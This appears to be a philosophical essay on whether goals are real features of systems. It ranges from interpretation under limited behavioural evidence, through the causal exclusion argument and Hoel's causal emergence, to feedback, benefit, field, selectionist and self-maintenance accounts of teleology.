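A mouse that turns left may be seeking the cheese, the warmth or the dark on the left, or may simply have a habit of turning left. An experimenter can test these explanations by moving the cheese to the right and leaving everything else in place. If each such test rules out half of the remaining candidate explanations, ten tests will reduce a thousand candidates to one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that new environments can remove this sort of ambiguity when the system always acts optimally, but the problem they raise arises because the system may not act optimally.

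New environments also count against the trivial goals, though they do not contradict them. Suppose we fit the thermostat with a dial and turn it to 25. Someone who thinks the thermostat keeps the room at the temperature on the dial can predict what will happen, but someone who believes in the bomb has to see what happens and then add to the story to explain it. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows all the system's responses from the start, so their framework does not favour a goal for predicting responses nobody has seen yet.

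We can also look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives the conditions for assigning beliefs to a machine's internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to act without seeing the whole state of the world.) When a signal moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must follow by Bayes' rule from the signal and the belief assigned to the old state. The machine's output must also be the best action given the new belief and the goal that the interpretation assigns.

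In one of their examples, the machine stores a single number, which they interpret as its probability that a hidden feature of the world is in state 1 and not state 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. On this interpretation, the machine's next action changes the probability of state 1 to 0.45. The machine then receives a signal that occurs 90% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

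(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

and the machine does change its number to 0.648. If it had changed to 0.7, this interpretation would have been wrong, even if its next action had been the same.

This constraint can rule out interpretations that fit everything the machine does, but it still leaves many open. McGregor and colleagues note that a system can have more than one consistent interpretation of this general kind, and that the conditions for having one are fairly weak. Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, so a machine may reason perfectly about a world that does not exist. They also exclude the mouse that hates cheese and seeks it out, but only because their definition requires the best action. This requirement is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

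Goals could still be real even if a choice of frame remains after all the experiments. Suppose a woman walks towards the front of a train at one metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her speed is one metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct, but that does not make her movement an illusion. People who use different frames can convert each other's figures, and they will agree about whether she reaches the front of the train.

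Some choices about goals are like this. We can convert one account of the mouse into the other by changing two signs. One biologist may count an infected ant as a single system and another may count the ant and its fluke as two, but both will agree that the climbing helps the fluke and not the ant. The comparison fails for Ella, because Brown and Jones cannot convert their accounts into each other and disagree about what will happen. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames precisely enough to tell how many could be converted.

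### Unknown goals and absent goals

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about translation. The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that nothing the speaker did could show which. He concluded that there was no fact about which translation was correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence always leaves several theories open, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees, but that even the whole truth about nature would leave the translation open.

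Quine argued that there is no fact about which of several rival translations is correct. Whether or not he was right, we can ask whether there is a fact about which goal a system has. Suppose that a mouse has only ever found cheese in warm places. Nobody knows whether it is after the cheese or the warmth, but it would behave in some particular way if somebody separated them, so there is a fact about its goal that we don't yet know. In contrast, even complete knowledge of mice would not reveal an attitude to the legal ownership of cheese.

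The mathematical results do not fit neatly into either category. McGregor and colleagues, and Armstrong and Mindermann, assume that the observer knows everything about how the system would behave, so more experiments would not help. But behaviour leaves out the system's internal workings and history, which some philosophers think are what give it a goal. The results show that behaviour does not determine a single goal, even with a preference for simplicity. To conclude that there is no fact about the goal, we would also have to assume that only behaviour is relevant.

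Dennett goes further and thinks that no deeper fact about Ella would settle which account was right. A complete description of her brain might show what she was about to do, but both accounts leave out most of that detail, and the description might not show which account left out the right things. If so, some of Ella's goals are indeterminate, but many are not, because Brown and Jones agree about most of what she wants. Both would expect her to duck if someone threw a brick at her.

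To show that a system has no goal at all, we would have to show that a description without goals works just as well. This is true of the stone on the beach, since someone who knows its weight and the force of the waves learns nothing more from hearing that it wants the tide to come in. Having several good candidates for what Ella wants does not show that we could describe her just as well without goals.

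## Whether a higher-level pattern can be a cause

Even if attributing goals to Ella helps us predict what she does, those goals might not cause any of it. A storm often follows when a barometer's needle drops, but pushing the needle down doesn't start a storm. Ella's goals might be like the needle, and her neurons might cause everything she does. In that case, talking about her goals would still describe a pattern in her behaviour, but many people would hesitate to say that she really had them.

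### Weak and strong emergence

Describing a system by its goals leaves out most of the physical detail. This is a form of coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states of a system into fewer higher-level states. For example, "the room is at 20 degrees" is true of an enormous number of arrangements of air molecules. Jansma and Hoel note in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) that a system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. Most groupings are useless, since grouping the parts of a computer at random, for example, would mix pieces of different transistors and produce variables that predict hardly anything.

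An emergent pattern is a higher-level regularity that lower-level interactions produce and that we can describe in its own terms. It is weakly emergent if the parts and their interactions completely determine it, but we can derive it from them only by working through the interactions. Gliders in the Game of Life are weakly emergent, at least for someone who starts with only Conway's rule. A strongly emergent pattern would have powers that the parts and their interactions do not determine. If gliders were strongly emergent, a cell next to one might come on when the rule required it to stay off. Driesch's entelechy would have had powers of this kind.

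The claim that goals are emergent patterns requires only weak emergence. For a thermostat it requires even less, since the effect of the switch is easy to work out. If goals were strongly emergent, they would be real, but no mechanistic description could be complete.

In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) requires an emergent thing to be more than a useful pattern. It must depend on its physical parts at each moment, but also be distinct from them and have a distinctive effect on what happens. It is hard to see how a goal could meet the last condition if the parts already account for every movement.

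### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this difficulty into an argument about the mind in general, which applies directly to goals. Take an example from Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*. Jim says that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and walks to the kitchen. Four claims about his walk all seem plausible:

1. Jim's wanting coffee causes him to walk to the kitchen.
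2. His wanting coffee is not the same thing as the exact physical state of his brain, since he could have wanted coffee with his brain in a slightly different state.
3. Every bodily movement that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. In Jim's case, this is the state of his brain and the rest of his body.
4. A movement does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man at the same moment.

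These claims leave no causal role for the want. Jim's physical state already suffices for the walk, and the want is something other than that state, so it could also be a cause only by a coincidence like the one with the bullets. But people walk to kitchens every day, and nobody thinks each trip is a coincidence.

Kim preferred to give up the second claim and reduce the want to something physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* surveys other responses. Epiphenomenalists, for example, give up the first claim and accept that mental states cause nothing. Someone who believes in strong emergence could give up the third.

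If the argument works, it seems to apply to much more than goals. A hurricane is not the same thing as one exact arrangement of air molecules, because it would still be that hurricane with one molecule missing. The argument would then imply that the molecules, not the hurricane, flatten a barn in its path. Doctors, geologists and economists would also be studying things with no effects. Many philosophers therefore suspect that the argument relies on a mistaken idea of what a cause is.

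### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward developed a different account, interventionism. In Eronen's summary, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed except those through which X affects Y. To find out whether penicillin cures an infection, doctors give it to one group of patients and a placebo to a similar group. The intervention must affect recovery only through the drug. If the nurses also gave the penicillin group better food, a difference between the groups would not show that penicillin worked. Pushing down the barometer's needle does not change the weather, so by this definition the needle does not cause the weather.

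Jim's want can pass. Suppose, to keep things simple, that his brain has only six possible states and is now in state 2:

| Brain state | What Jim wants | Where he goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee | Kitchen |
| **2** | **Coffee** | **Kitchen** |
| 3 | Coffee | Kitchen |
| 4 | Fresh air | Garden |
| 5 | Fresh air | Garden |
| 6 | Fresh air | Garden |

If we move his brain to state 1 or 3, we change the physical detail but not the want, and he still goes to the kitchen. If we change the want, he goes to the garden, whichever of the other three states his brain ends up in. So his wanting coffee made the difference. State 2 was enough to send him to the kitchen, but it was more specific than necessary.

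Moving Jim's brain from state 2 to state 5 is also a physical change. An interventionist can agree, since nobody in this debate thinks a want can change while everything physical stays the same. But moving it from state 2 to state 3 is a physical change too, and that has no effect on where he goes. To say which physical changes do affect where he goes, we have to divide the six states into two groups, which are the states where he wants coffee and the states where he wants fresh air.

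List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, use this idea of difference-making against the principle behind Kim's argument. According to that principle, if a physical state suffices for an effect, no higher-level property that depends on that state can cause the effect. They argue that the principle is true in some cases and false in others. If Jim would have gone to the kitchen in any of the coffee states, the want excludes the physical state as the cause, which is the reverse of what Kim feared. But suppose Jim is so tired that in state 1 or 3 he would have wanted coffee and stayed in his chair. Then the want and the physical state both make a difference, so both are causes. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim relies on a slanted idea of causation, but thinks that List and Menzies put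 too much weight on whether it matters which physical state realises the want.

The answer also depends on how much detail we use to describe the movement. Whether Jim sets off on his left foot or his right may depend on the exact state of his brain, and his wanting coffee probably doesn't affect which foot he uses.

The requirement to keep other variables fixed creates a problem for this reply. Nobody can change what Jim wants while holding his brain in state 2, because state 2 is a state of wanting coffee. A critic can say that the effect of the want therefore can't be tested separately from the effect of the brain state. The natural answer is that no higher-level cause could be tested that way. Nobody could warm a kitchen while holding the motion of every air molecule fixed, yet warming the kitchen softens the butter. An experimenter has to hold fixed the *other* things that might send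 Jim to the kitchen, such as a ringing phone, but not whatever his want consists of.

Psychologists already run experiments like this. Eronen describes studies in which people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and are later told that the hat was red. When asked about the theft, they tend to report a red hat. The experimenters change a belief, and with it what people say, without needing to know which brain states are involved. One could do the same with a desire by giving salty crisps to half the people in an office and counting each group's trips to the water cooler.

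Someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect can accept all this and still hold that only the neurons do so. Eronen does not try to refute that view. He judges interventionism by how useful it is for finding and testing causes, and does not treat it as an analysis of the word "cause". If he is right, Jim's desire for coffee is a cause in the same sense that penicillin is. That is probably all most people mean when they say that he went to the kitchen because he wanted coffee.

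### The "Free Lunch" sign

Dennett took a similar view in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Some readers of a draft had understood him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers, and he replied that their notion of causation was too simple. His example is a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in the window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because it more reliably leads New Yorkers to believe that lunch is free. Changing its colour or typography will affect the crowd less than changing its meaning.

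If the owner changes "Free" to "Fresh" on the sign, the ink is much the same but most of the crowd will go elsewhere. If he translates the sign into Japanese, every mark changes and the crowd in Tokyo grows. Desires matter too, since the sign will attract fewer people at three o'clock, when most have eaten.

Dennett concluded that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. He added that the pattern must involve a difference that experimenters can test by manipulating variables. The sign meets this condition, but the barometer's needle does not, because moving the needle does not change the weather, even though its position predicts storms. Dennett also reported a colleague's remark that he was echoing Aristotle, who complained that earlier philosophers had ignored final causes.

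Eronen complains that Dennett never connected these remarks to a theory of causation, a gap that interventionism is meant to fill. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects more broadly that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the level of beliefs and desires relates to the physical levels below it.

### When the coarser description scores higher

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how such levels are related. In 2013, he and his colleagues proposed that a higher-level description can have stronger causal relationships than a complete description of the parts, which they called causal emergence. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) illustrates this with a system of four states. Three of them lead at random to one another or back to themselves, and the fourth always leads to itself.

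The system has four states. From any of the first three, it is equally likely to go next to any of those three, including the one it is already in. The fourth state always leads back to itself. Hoel's measure, effective information, is the number of bits of information that the present state gives us about the next one if we set the system to each state equally often.

If we start the fly in each of the four places equally often, it is also equally likely to be in each of them a minute later. Before we know where it started, our uncertainty is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we learn that it started in a room, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. If it started in the jar, none remains. The fly starts in a room three times out of four, so

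effective information = 2 − (¾ × 1.58 + ¼ × 0) ≈ 0.81 bits

We can group the three rooms together and call the fly "loose" when it is in any of them. A loose fly stays loose, and a fly in the jar stays in the jar. If we start the fly in each condition equally often, we have 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none afterwards. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the description that treats each room separately.

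Hoel compares this to sending messages down a noisy line. A sender who chose among the four places could in theory send 2 bits a minute, but the receiver would often mistake one room for another. A sender who used only "loose" and "in the jar" would send 1 bit a minute with no mistakes. Hoel regards higher levels as codes that correct errors in this way.

The gain does not require randomness like the fly's. In Hoel's example of a network of six logic gates, each gate is on only if both its inputs were on a moment before. The full description scores 2.43 bits and the best higher-level description scores 3 bits, because many detailed states lead to the same next state.

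There can be no gain if each state always leads to one next state and no two states lead to the same one, as in an isolated system in classical mechanics. Hoel (2025) replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that even if all uncertainty came from our ignorance, this would hold only for a closed model of the entire universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside. If he is right, causal emergence may depend on our treating part of the world as a separate system, and people can disagree about where its boundary lies.

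### Where the extra information comes from

Critics of the theory object that the two scores come from different experiments. When we started the fly in each of the four places equally often, it began in the jar a quarter of the time. When we used the two groups, it began in the jar half the time and in each room only a sixth of the time. If we keep the starting frequencies the same, the difference disappears:

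| How often the fly starts in each place | Four places | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ in each room, ¼ in the jar | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙ in each room, ½ in the jar | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one, which have different starting frequencies. If the starting frequencies are the same, grouping states can never increase the information, because anyone with the detailed description can do the grouping herself.

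Hoel had already acknowledged in 2016 that a higher-level model can "warp" the distribution of interventions. He thought this was how higher levels made better use of a system's capacity, just as a good code uses some signals more than others. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports his argument that equal frequencies are the most reasonable choice when we know nothing about the inputs. But if we know nothing about where the fly is, we could give equal weight to the four places or to the two groups, and we have no basis for choosing between them. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes a related criticism, that the theory lets a distortion in the model obscure the system being modeled. Some later versions of the theory also require the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones with a certain accuracy.

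In his 2025 theory, Hoel measures how far the causes at each level are sufficient and necessary for their effects, instead of comparing numbers of bits. One of his scores amounts to dividing the information by the most that a system with that number of states could carry. For the fly's four places, this gives 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41. For the two groups, it gives 1/1 = 1 if we start the fly in each group equally often, and 0.81/1 = 0.81 if we keep the original frequencies, with the fly in the jar a quarter of the time. The higher level scores higher in both cases, so Jansma and Hoel can say that the existence of emergence no longer depends on using equal frequencies.

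This answers the objection about frequencies, but the gain now comes from dividing by the maximum. With the original frequencies, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the coarser one scores higher only because its maximum is lower. In the same way, a teacher could raise a pupil's mark from 8 out of 20 to 8 out of 10 by removing ten questions the pupil got wrong.

Hoel could reply that those were bad questions. Which room the fly is in makes no difference to where it goes next, so an account of causes should leave it out. His own example is a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules was not, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. This defence is reasonable and much the same as the interventionist's argument about Jim, but it supports a more modest conclusion than "the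 map is better than the territory". The higher level leaves out differences that have no effect, but it adds no information that the full description lacks.

The observer still has less freedom than this dispute may suggest. In a system of six states, Jansma and Hoel found that the full description scored 0.63, one grouping scored 0.13, and another grouping with the same number of groups scored 0.84. Once someone has chosen the measure, the system determines which groupings do well. Jansma and Hoel are also stricter than Dennett, since they hold that a higher level that offered only compression would merely be convenient for an observer. But their models have at most 40 states, with transition probabilities known in advance, so their results are far from showing that "wants cheese" is one of the best groupings of a mouse's brain states.

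### From causes to goals

If Jim's want makes a difference to where he goes, it does so whether or not anyone is watching him, so it is not observer-relative in the way that Orion is. Interventions can also help show whose goal it is. Prediction alone could not show this for Stich's puppet, but if we change what the Martians want, the puppet will do something else. Similarly, if an infected ant stopped climbing when somebody removed its fluke, we would have good reason to connect the climbing with the fluke.

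But the system must contain something that can be changed. If you turn a thermostat's dial from 20 to 25, the room gets warmer. If you instead replace its metal strip with an electronic sensor and leave the dial alone, the temperature stays about the same. The setting is a feature of the thermostat, whether or not we call it a goal. Saying that a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom only redescribes where it rolls, because the marble has no such setting. To make it settle somewhere else, you would have to tilt or reshape the bowl.

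The same would be true of Jim if "he wants coffee" meant only that he tends to go where the coffee is. His want could not then explain that tendency, because it would *be* that tendency. Dennett sometimes treated beliefs and desires as equivalent to facts about behaviour. Eronen disagrees, but does not think we therefore have to accept Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain. Whether animals and neural networks have internal representations of their goals is an experimental question.

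Even when something in the system does make a difference, we may have no reason to call it a goal. Whether the fly is loose or in the jar affects where it will be in a minute, but being in the jar is not the fly's goal. We also can't use causal relevance to decide whether the mouse likes cheese, or hates it and seeks it out. Both accounts group the mouse's states in the same way, so any intervention that removes the liking on one account removes the hatred on the other, with the same effect on what the mouse does. An experiment can establish, as a fact about the mouse, that something in it makes it go for the cheese, but we need a further reason to call that a desire for cheese.

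## Accounts that place goals in the system itself

Philosophers and scientists have tried to say what a system must be like to have a goal, whether or not anybody describes it as having one. They have based their answers on how a system corrects its errors, whom its behaviour benefits, what surrounds it, how it came to exist and how it keeps itself going.

### Correcting errors

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow analysed goal-directed behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), thinks they were probably the first to do so. In a feedback loop, some of a system's output returns to it as input, and in negative feedback the returning signal reduces the error. A homing torpedo picks up the sound of a ship and turns towards it, which changes the sound it picks up next. If it has turned too far,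 it turns back. Engineers understood every step of this process, and none involved the future affecting the present.

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel shifted the emphasis from the device to what it can do. Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by different paths or from different starting points, and their persistence, the ability to get back on course after a disturbance. One of his examples was the water content of our blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone drinks a litre of water, which would otherwise make the blood too dilute, the kidneys work faster and the muscles release less, so the level returns to about 90%. After a long run in the heat, the kidneys slow down and the muscles release more.

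Nagel used the term "primary variation" for a change that would by itself take a system out of its goal state. On his account, a system is goal-directed if its parts respond to a range of primary variations in ways that tend to restore that state, and a wider range makes the system more goal-directed. He deliberately left purposes out of this definition. He thought that explanations by goals and explanations by mechanisms differed mainly in emphasis.

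A marble in a bowl also meets the conditions of persistence and plasticity. Nagel admitted that these two conditions alone would make almost every process goal-directed, so he also required the variables controlling the system to be independent of one another. His example was the governor on a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. If you disconnect the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed. The marble doesn't meet the independence requirement, because under the laws of motion its position determines the force that pulls it back.

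In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau tried several ways of making this condition precise and found a counterexample to each. If it is enough that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets the condition, because gravity and the temperature of the rubber both affect how it swings. If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets the condition. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum does not meet it, but neither do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the water in the blood.

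Nagel's last suggestion was that the system's own structure must balance the disturbances, as the connected governor does. Bedau replied that the bowl's structure does this too, because the marble will no longer come back if you slice off the bowl's sides. Making the system more complicated doesn't help either. Bedau imagined a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it seemed to him no more goal-directed than any other.

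A defender can return to the original proposal and require negative feedback. Tugby agrees that this excludes the marble, since nothing in the bowl detects an error and responds to it. The requirement also fits the difference between the marble and a thermostat, whose setting someone can change without rebuilding the device.

A cat waiting at an empty mouse hole is a harder case. Presumably its goal is to catch a mouse, but with no mouse there, it can't show plasticity by taking different paths to one, and it gets no signal from one to correct its aim. Tugby considers missing goals of this kind a more serious problem for the feedback account than the marble. If a system can have a goal it never reaches, its behaviour may not show which goal that is. He gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept. The baby may have wanted milk, play or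 a cuddle, and the crying led to none of them.

One way to identify a system's goal is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. A cat would pounce to whichever side a mouse came out on, and a thermostat keeps its ability to correct the temperature even when no correction is needed. But the cat would also pounce on a vole or a piece of string, so this test does not single out mice as its goal. Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help to identify a goal, but he thinks it is better to look directly at what is inside the system.

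Tugby goes further and argues that some things in nature are irreducibly directed at ends. He starts from powers, the abilities or tendencies that things have even when they are not exercising them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. He suggests that goal-directedness depends on certain powers in a suitably organised system, so the cat can be aiming at a mouse that isn't there. But a fragile glass isn't trying to break, so whatever we think of powers, the difference between the cat and the glass must lie mostly in their organisation, which Nagel was already trying to describe.

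Without Tugby's addition, the feedback account gives objective conditions for attributing a goal. The blood's water level recovers whether or not a physiologist is measuring it. But for Nagel, calling a system goal-directed meant that its parts were organised in a certain way. He did not claim to have found a goal in addition to the mechanism.

### The good of the system

Bedau's own explanation was that the marble's behaviour does nobody any good. A woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, and a steam engine's owners benefit from its governor, but a marble can reach the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anything.

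According to Bedau, a marble rolling in a bowl can be part of a system with a goal if something benefits from it. He imagined a creature with an organ like a marble in a bowl, which helps it keep its balance. The marble rolls exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but the organ has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. The same is true if people use a marble and bowl to check that a surface is stable. Putting the bowl into a larger system would not be enough without a benefit, because a solar system may be very complicated and still have no goals.

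Bedau denied that this makes goals depend on our interests, and he gave three reasons. If a system had a goal only because people cared about its end-state, there would have been no goals before there were people. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they pursue goals without anyone taking an interest in them. And becoming fascinated by whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal.

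Bedau meant what is good for the system or for someone who uses it. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant presumably has no feelings about it. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to continue, but he denied that the water is good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests and can't be better or worse off. He admitted that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he did not offer.

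Some goals harm whoever has them. A dog that laps up antifreeze because it tastes sweet is pursuing something, but the antifreeze may kill it. Bedau could answer that drinking what tastes good usually benefits an animal, or did in the past. That is plausible, but it means the benefit need not come from the behaviour we are trying to explain.

Bedau's account leaves partly open whether goals are objective. If judgements about value only express our feelings, so do judgements about goals. But Bedau pointed out that he needed only the kind of good involved in a plant being healthy, not ethical values such as justice. Botanists can find out whether a plant is healthy, so it seems reasonable to count at least this kind of good as a fact about the plant.

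### Guidance by a larger structure

McShea and Babcock accept the conclusion Bedau was trying to avoid. They think a ball in a bowl really is goal-directed, though only slightly. In their "field theory", a larger physical structure, called a field, surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. The field may consist of light, sound, gravity or a chemical.

One of field theory's main examples is a bacterium in a food gradient. The gradient extends over the bacterium's whole journey, so wherever it ends up, there is more food on one side than the other. This is why it can recover from a disturbance (persistence) and start from anywhere in the gradient (plasticity). Field theory explains why persistence and plasticity occur together, whereas Nagel had only described them.

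The same idea covers a dung beetle, which has to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile before another beetle steals it. Rough ground keeps knocking the beetle off course, but it can correct its path using the Milky Way. A watch that receives the time from a phone also corrects itself, because the phone's signal reaches it wherever the owner goes, whereas a mechanical watch that has lost five minutes stays slow until somebody resets it.

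McShea and Babcock use such cases to reject the choice between mechanism and goal. The gradient is physical but not a part of the bacterium, and like the sunlight that a sunflower follows, it supplies information that the machinery inside lacks. An explanation can therefore refer to something outside the system's parts without bringing in anything non-physical, though people often assume otherwise, and explaining behavior by the gradient doesn't compete with explaining it by the machinery. This is sensible, but it depends largely on where we draw the boundary. If we take the bacterium and its surroundings as one system, the gradient is another part of the mechanism, in the minimal sense of that word.

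They are aware of this, and insist on always defining "internal" and "external" relative to some level. In a fruit fly embryo, large chemical gradients help determine where the head and limbs will form. These gradients are external to the cells they guide but internal to the embryo.

When a bean germinates on its side, its shoot bends upwards and its root bends downwards, although both are in the same gravitational field. Gravity provides a direction, but something in the shoot and the root must explain why they respond to it differently. McShea and Babcock could agree, since they never suggested that fields work without machinery. But in that case the goal belongs to the way the plant responds to the field, rather than to the field or the plant, and that response is as objective as the plant's height.

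The cat at the empty hole is difficult for a theory of external guidance, because no mouse is there to produce a field. McShea and Babcock speculate that a want is itself a field, perhaps of nervous activity, inside the brain but surrounding the circuits that control thought and movement. When a man walking to the post office stops to talk to a neighbour, this field persists and afterwards nudges him back on his way. Such a field could keep the cat at the hole even without a mouse. They say that nothing known about the brain contradicts the proposal, but that there is no positive evidence for it either.

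They think goal-directedness comes in degrees that depend on the complexity of the guidance. The marble in the bowl has only one level of guidance, a solid object in a gravitational field. The beetle has many levels, with fields and smaller structures nested inside one another, and it has other such systems for avoiding obstacles, finding mates and controlling its growth. A concept that applies to almost everything can still be useful, as mass is, although Nagel worried that it would not be. But we can weigh things, and nobody has yet shown that counting levels gives a comparable scale for goals.

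### What a trait was selected for

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea behind Larry Wright's analysis of function into an account based on natural selection. On this account, a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that led selection to preserve it. For example, when a donkey curls its top lip, it exposes an organ that detects pheromones. If donkeys curl their lips today because doing so helped earlier donkeys detect pheromones, then that is the movement's function.

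The account is especially good at explaining failure. A badly diseased heart can't pump blood, and neither can a wooden spoon, but only the heart is defective. Hearts are here because earlier hearts pumped blood, but spoons have no such history. Likewise, if earlier cats that waited at holes caught more mice and left more kittens, then the cat's waiting is for catching mice, even when the hole is empty. This gives the waiting a function, but an animal's goal may still differ from the function of its behavior, as with the plankton that follow the light.

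Suppose that some molecules in a swamp form, by chance, an exact duplicate of the cat. It finds a mouse hole and settles down to wait. It has no ancestors, so according to the selectionist account its heart has no function and its waiting is not for anything. But you would predict its next move just as you would the original cat's, and it would be just as dangerous to a mouse that came out of the hole.

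Selectionists generally accept that functions depend on history, and they can dismiss intuitions to the contrary. A piece of paper that formed by chance in the swamp would likewise not be a genuine ten-pound note, even if it had all the markings of one. This reply works well for the question of why something is there. Cats have whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats, whereas the duplicate cat has them only by coincidence. The reply works less well for the question of what the animal is trying to do. A vet would have the same reasons to treat the duplicate for heart disease as to treat an ordinary cat, and a mouse would have the same reasons to avoid it.

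Some real cases raise a similar problem. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, which probably did not originally evolve for digging. Tugby follows the philosopher Christopher Boorse in treating digging as one of the flippers' functions anyway. A selectionist might answer that turtles that dug badly would have left fewer young, so selection has since helped to keep the flippers suitable for digging. The opposite difficulty arises with some fish that live in darkness and never see anything, but whose ancestors' eyes were for seeing. On some versions of the account, the eyes of these fish are still for seeing.

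Selection can also preserve a trait that harms the animal that has it. Okasha describes male fruit flies with a variant of the X chromosome that prevents them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These flies produce far fewer viable sperm, but those sperm carry the X variant, so it spreads. The trait persists because its effect benefits the chromosome, even though it harms the fly. Like the ant with the fluke, the fly lacks complete "unity of purpose", Okasha's term for having traits that all serve the same end. Most organisms come close, because they have evolved ways to suppress conflicts among their genes.

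The history of selection is a matter of fact and does not depend on our interest in the cat. But we could not discover it by examining the cat, however closely. Selectionists therefore give an objective answer to what a trait is for, without locating that answer in the system as it is now.

### Whether functions depend on goals

Tugby thinks that functions depend on goals and that the selectionists explain things in the wrong order. He accepts that selection explains why many traits exist, but wants a definition of function that also covers pocketbooks, chairs, and traits that acquired their uses by accident.

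The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a thing's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. On this view, the duplicate cat's heart has a function because it helps circulate the duplicate's blood. However, the definition is too broad. Mist helps produce rainbows, but no meteorologist would call that its function. Cummins answered that a function is relative to the capacity the investigator wants to explain. Tugby objects that hearts would then have no function unless somebody was interested in them.

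Tugby prefers Boorse's definition, on which something performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system. When a soldier's pocketbook stops a bullet, it performs a function on that occasion because it contributes to the soldier's goal of staying alive. A gene that causes cancer does not perform a function by damaging the body, since the damage works against the organism's survival. Mist has no function in the weather, presumably because the weather has no goal. If Boorse and Tugby are right, explaining goals in terms of functions would be circular.

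Boorse says that a function is normal for an organ if organs of that type typically perform it. If an epidemic stopped most of the hearts in the world, pumping would no longer be typical, but we would still call the stopped hearts defective. Boorse therefore considers what hearts have done over a longer period, apparently anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years. So although his account was supposed to do without a history of selection, it still needs some history to explain what makes a heart defective.

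The case for making functions depend on goals is strongest for tools and accidents, where we have to know what somebody wanted. It is weaker for traits like the grit in grass, which spread by natural selection because grittier plants left more seed. Tugby can redescribe this as a contribution to the goal of the genes' survival, but the explanation is complete without that goal. Perhaps "function" has more than one use. Tugby mentions the philosopher Justin Garson's distinction between asking why a trait is there and asking what it does.

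### Keeping oneself going

Other philosophers look for goals in how an organism maintains itself. The idea draws partly on Kant's description of a tree as having parts that produce one another, but its recent defenders do not think an organism's goals depend on how we judge it. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard developed one version in 2002, and Matteo Mossio and colleagues another in 2009. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), extend the approach to behaviour.

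The heart pumps blood to the lungs, liver and other organs, which need it to keep working, and the heart depends on them in turn. If the heart pumps too slowly, the organism begins to fail, and the heart fails with it. What the organism needs to keep going therefore sets a norm, a standard by which the heart can do well or badly. This norm can change with the circumstances. Someone who has been holding her breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has not.

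This account has no difficulty with the duplicate cat. The cat's organs depend on one another from the moment it forms, so its heart has a function before it has any history. The account also explains why water is good for a plant, an explanation Bedau lacked. The plant uses water to maintain the organisation that makes it a plant, and that organisation breaks down without enough water.

But a candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. The rising hot gas draws in fresh air from below. If self-maintenance were enough for a system to have goals, wax would be good for the flame and a draught would be bad for it.

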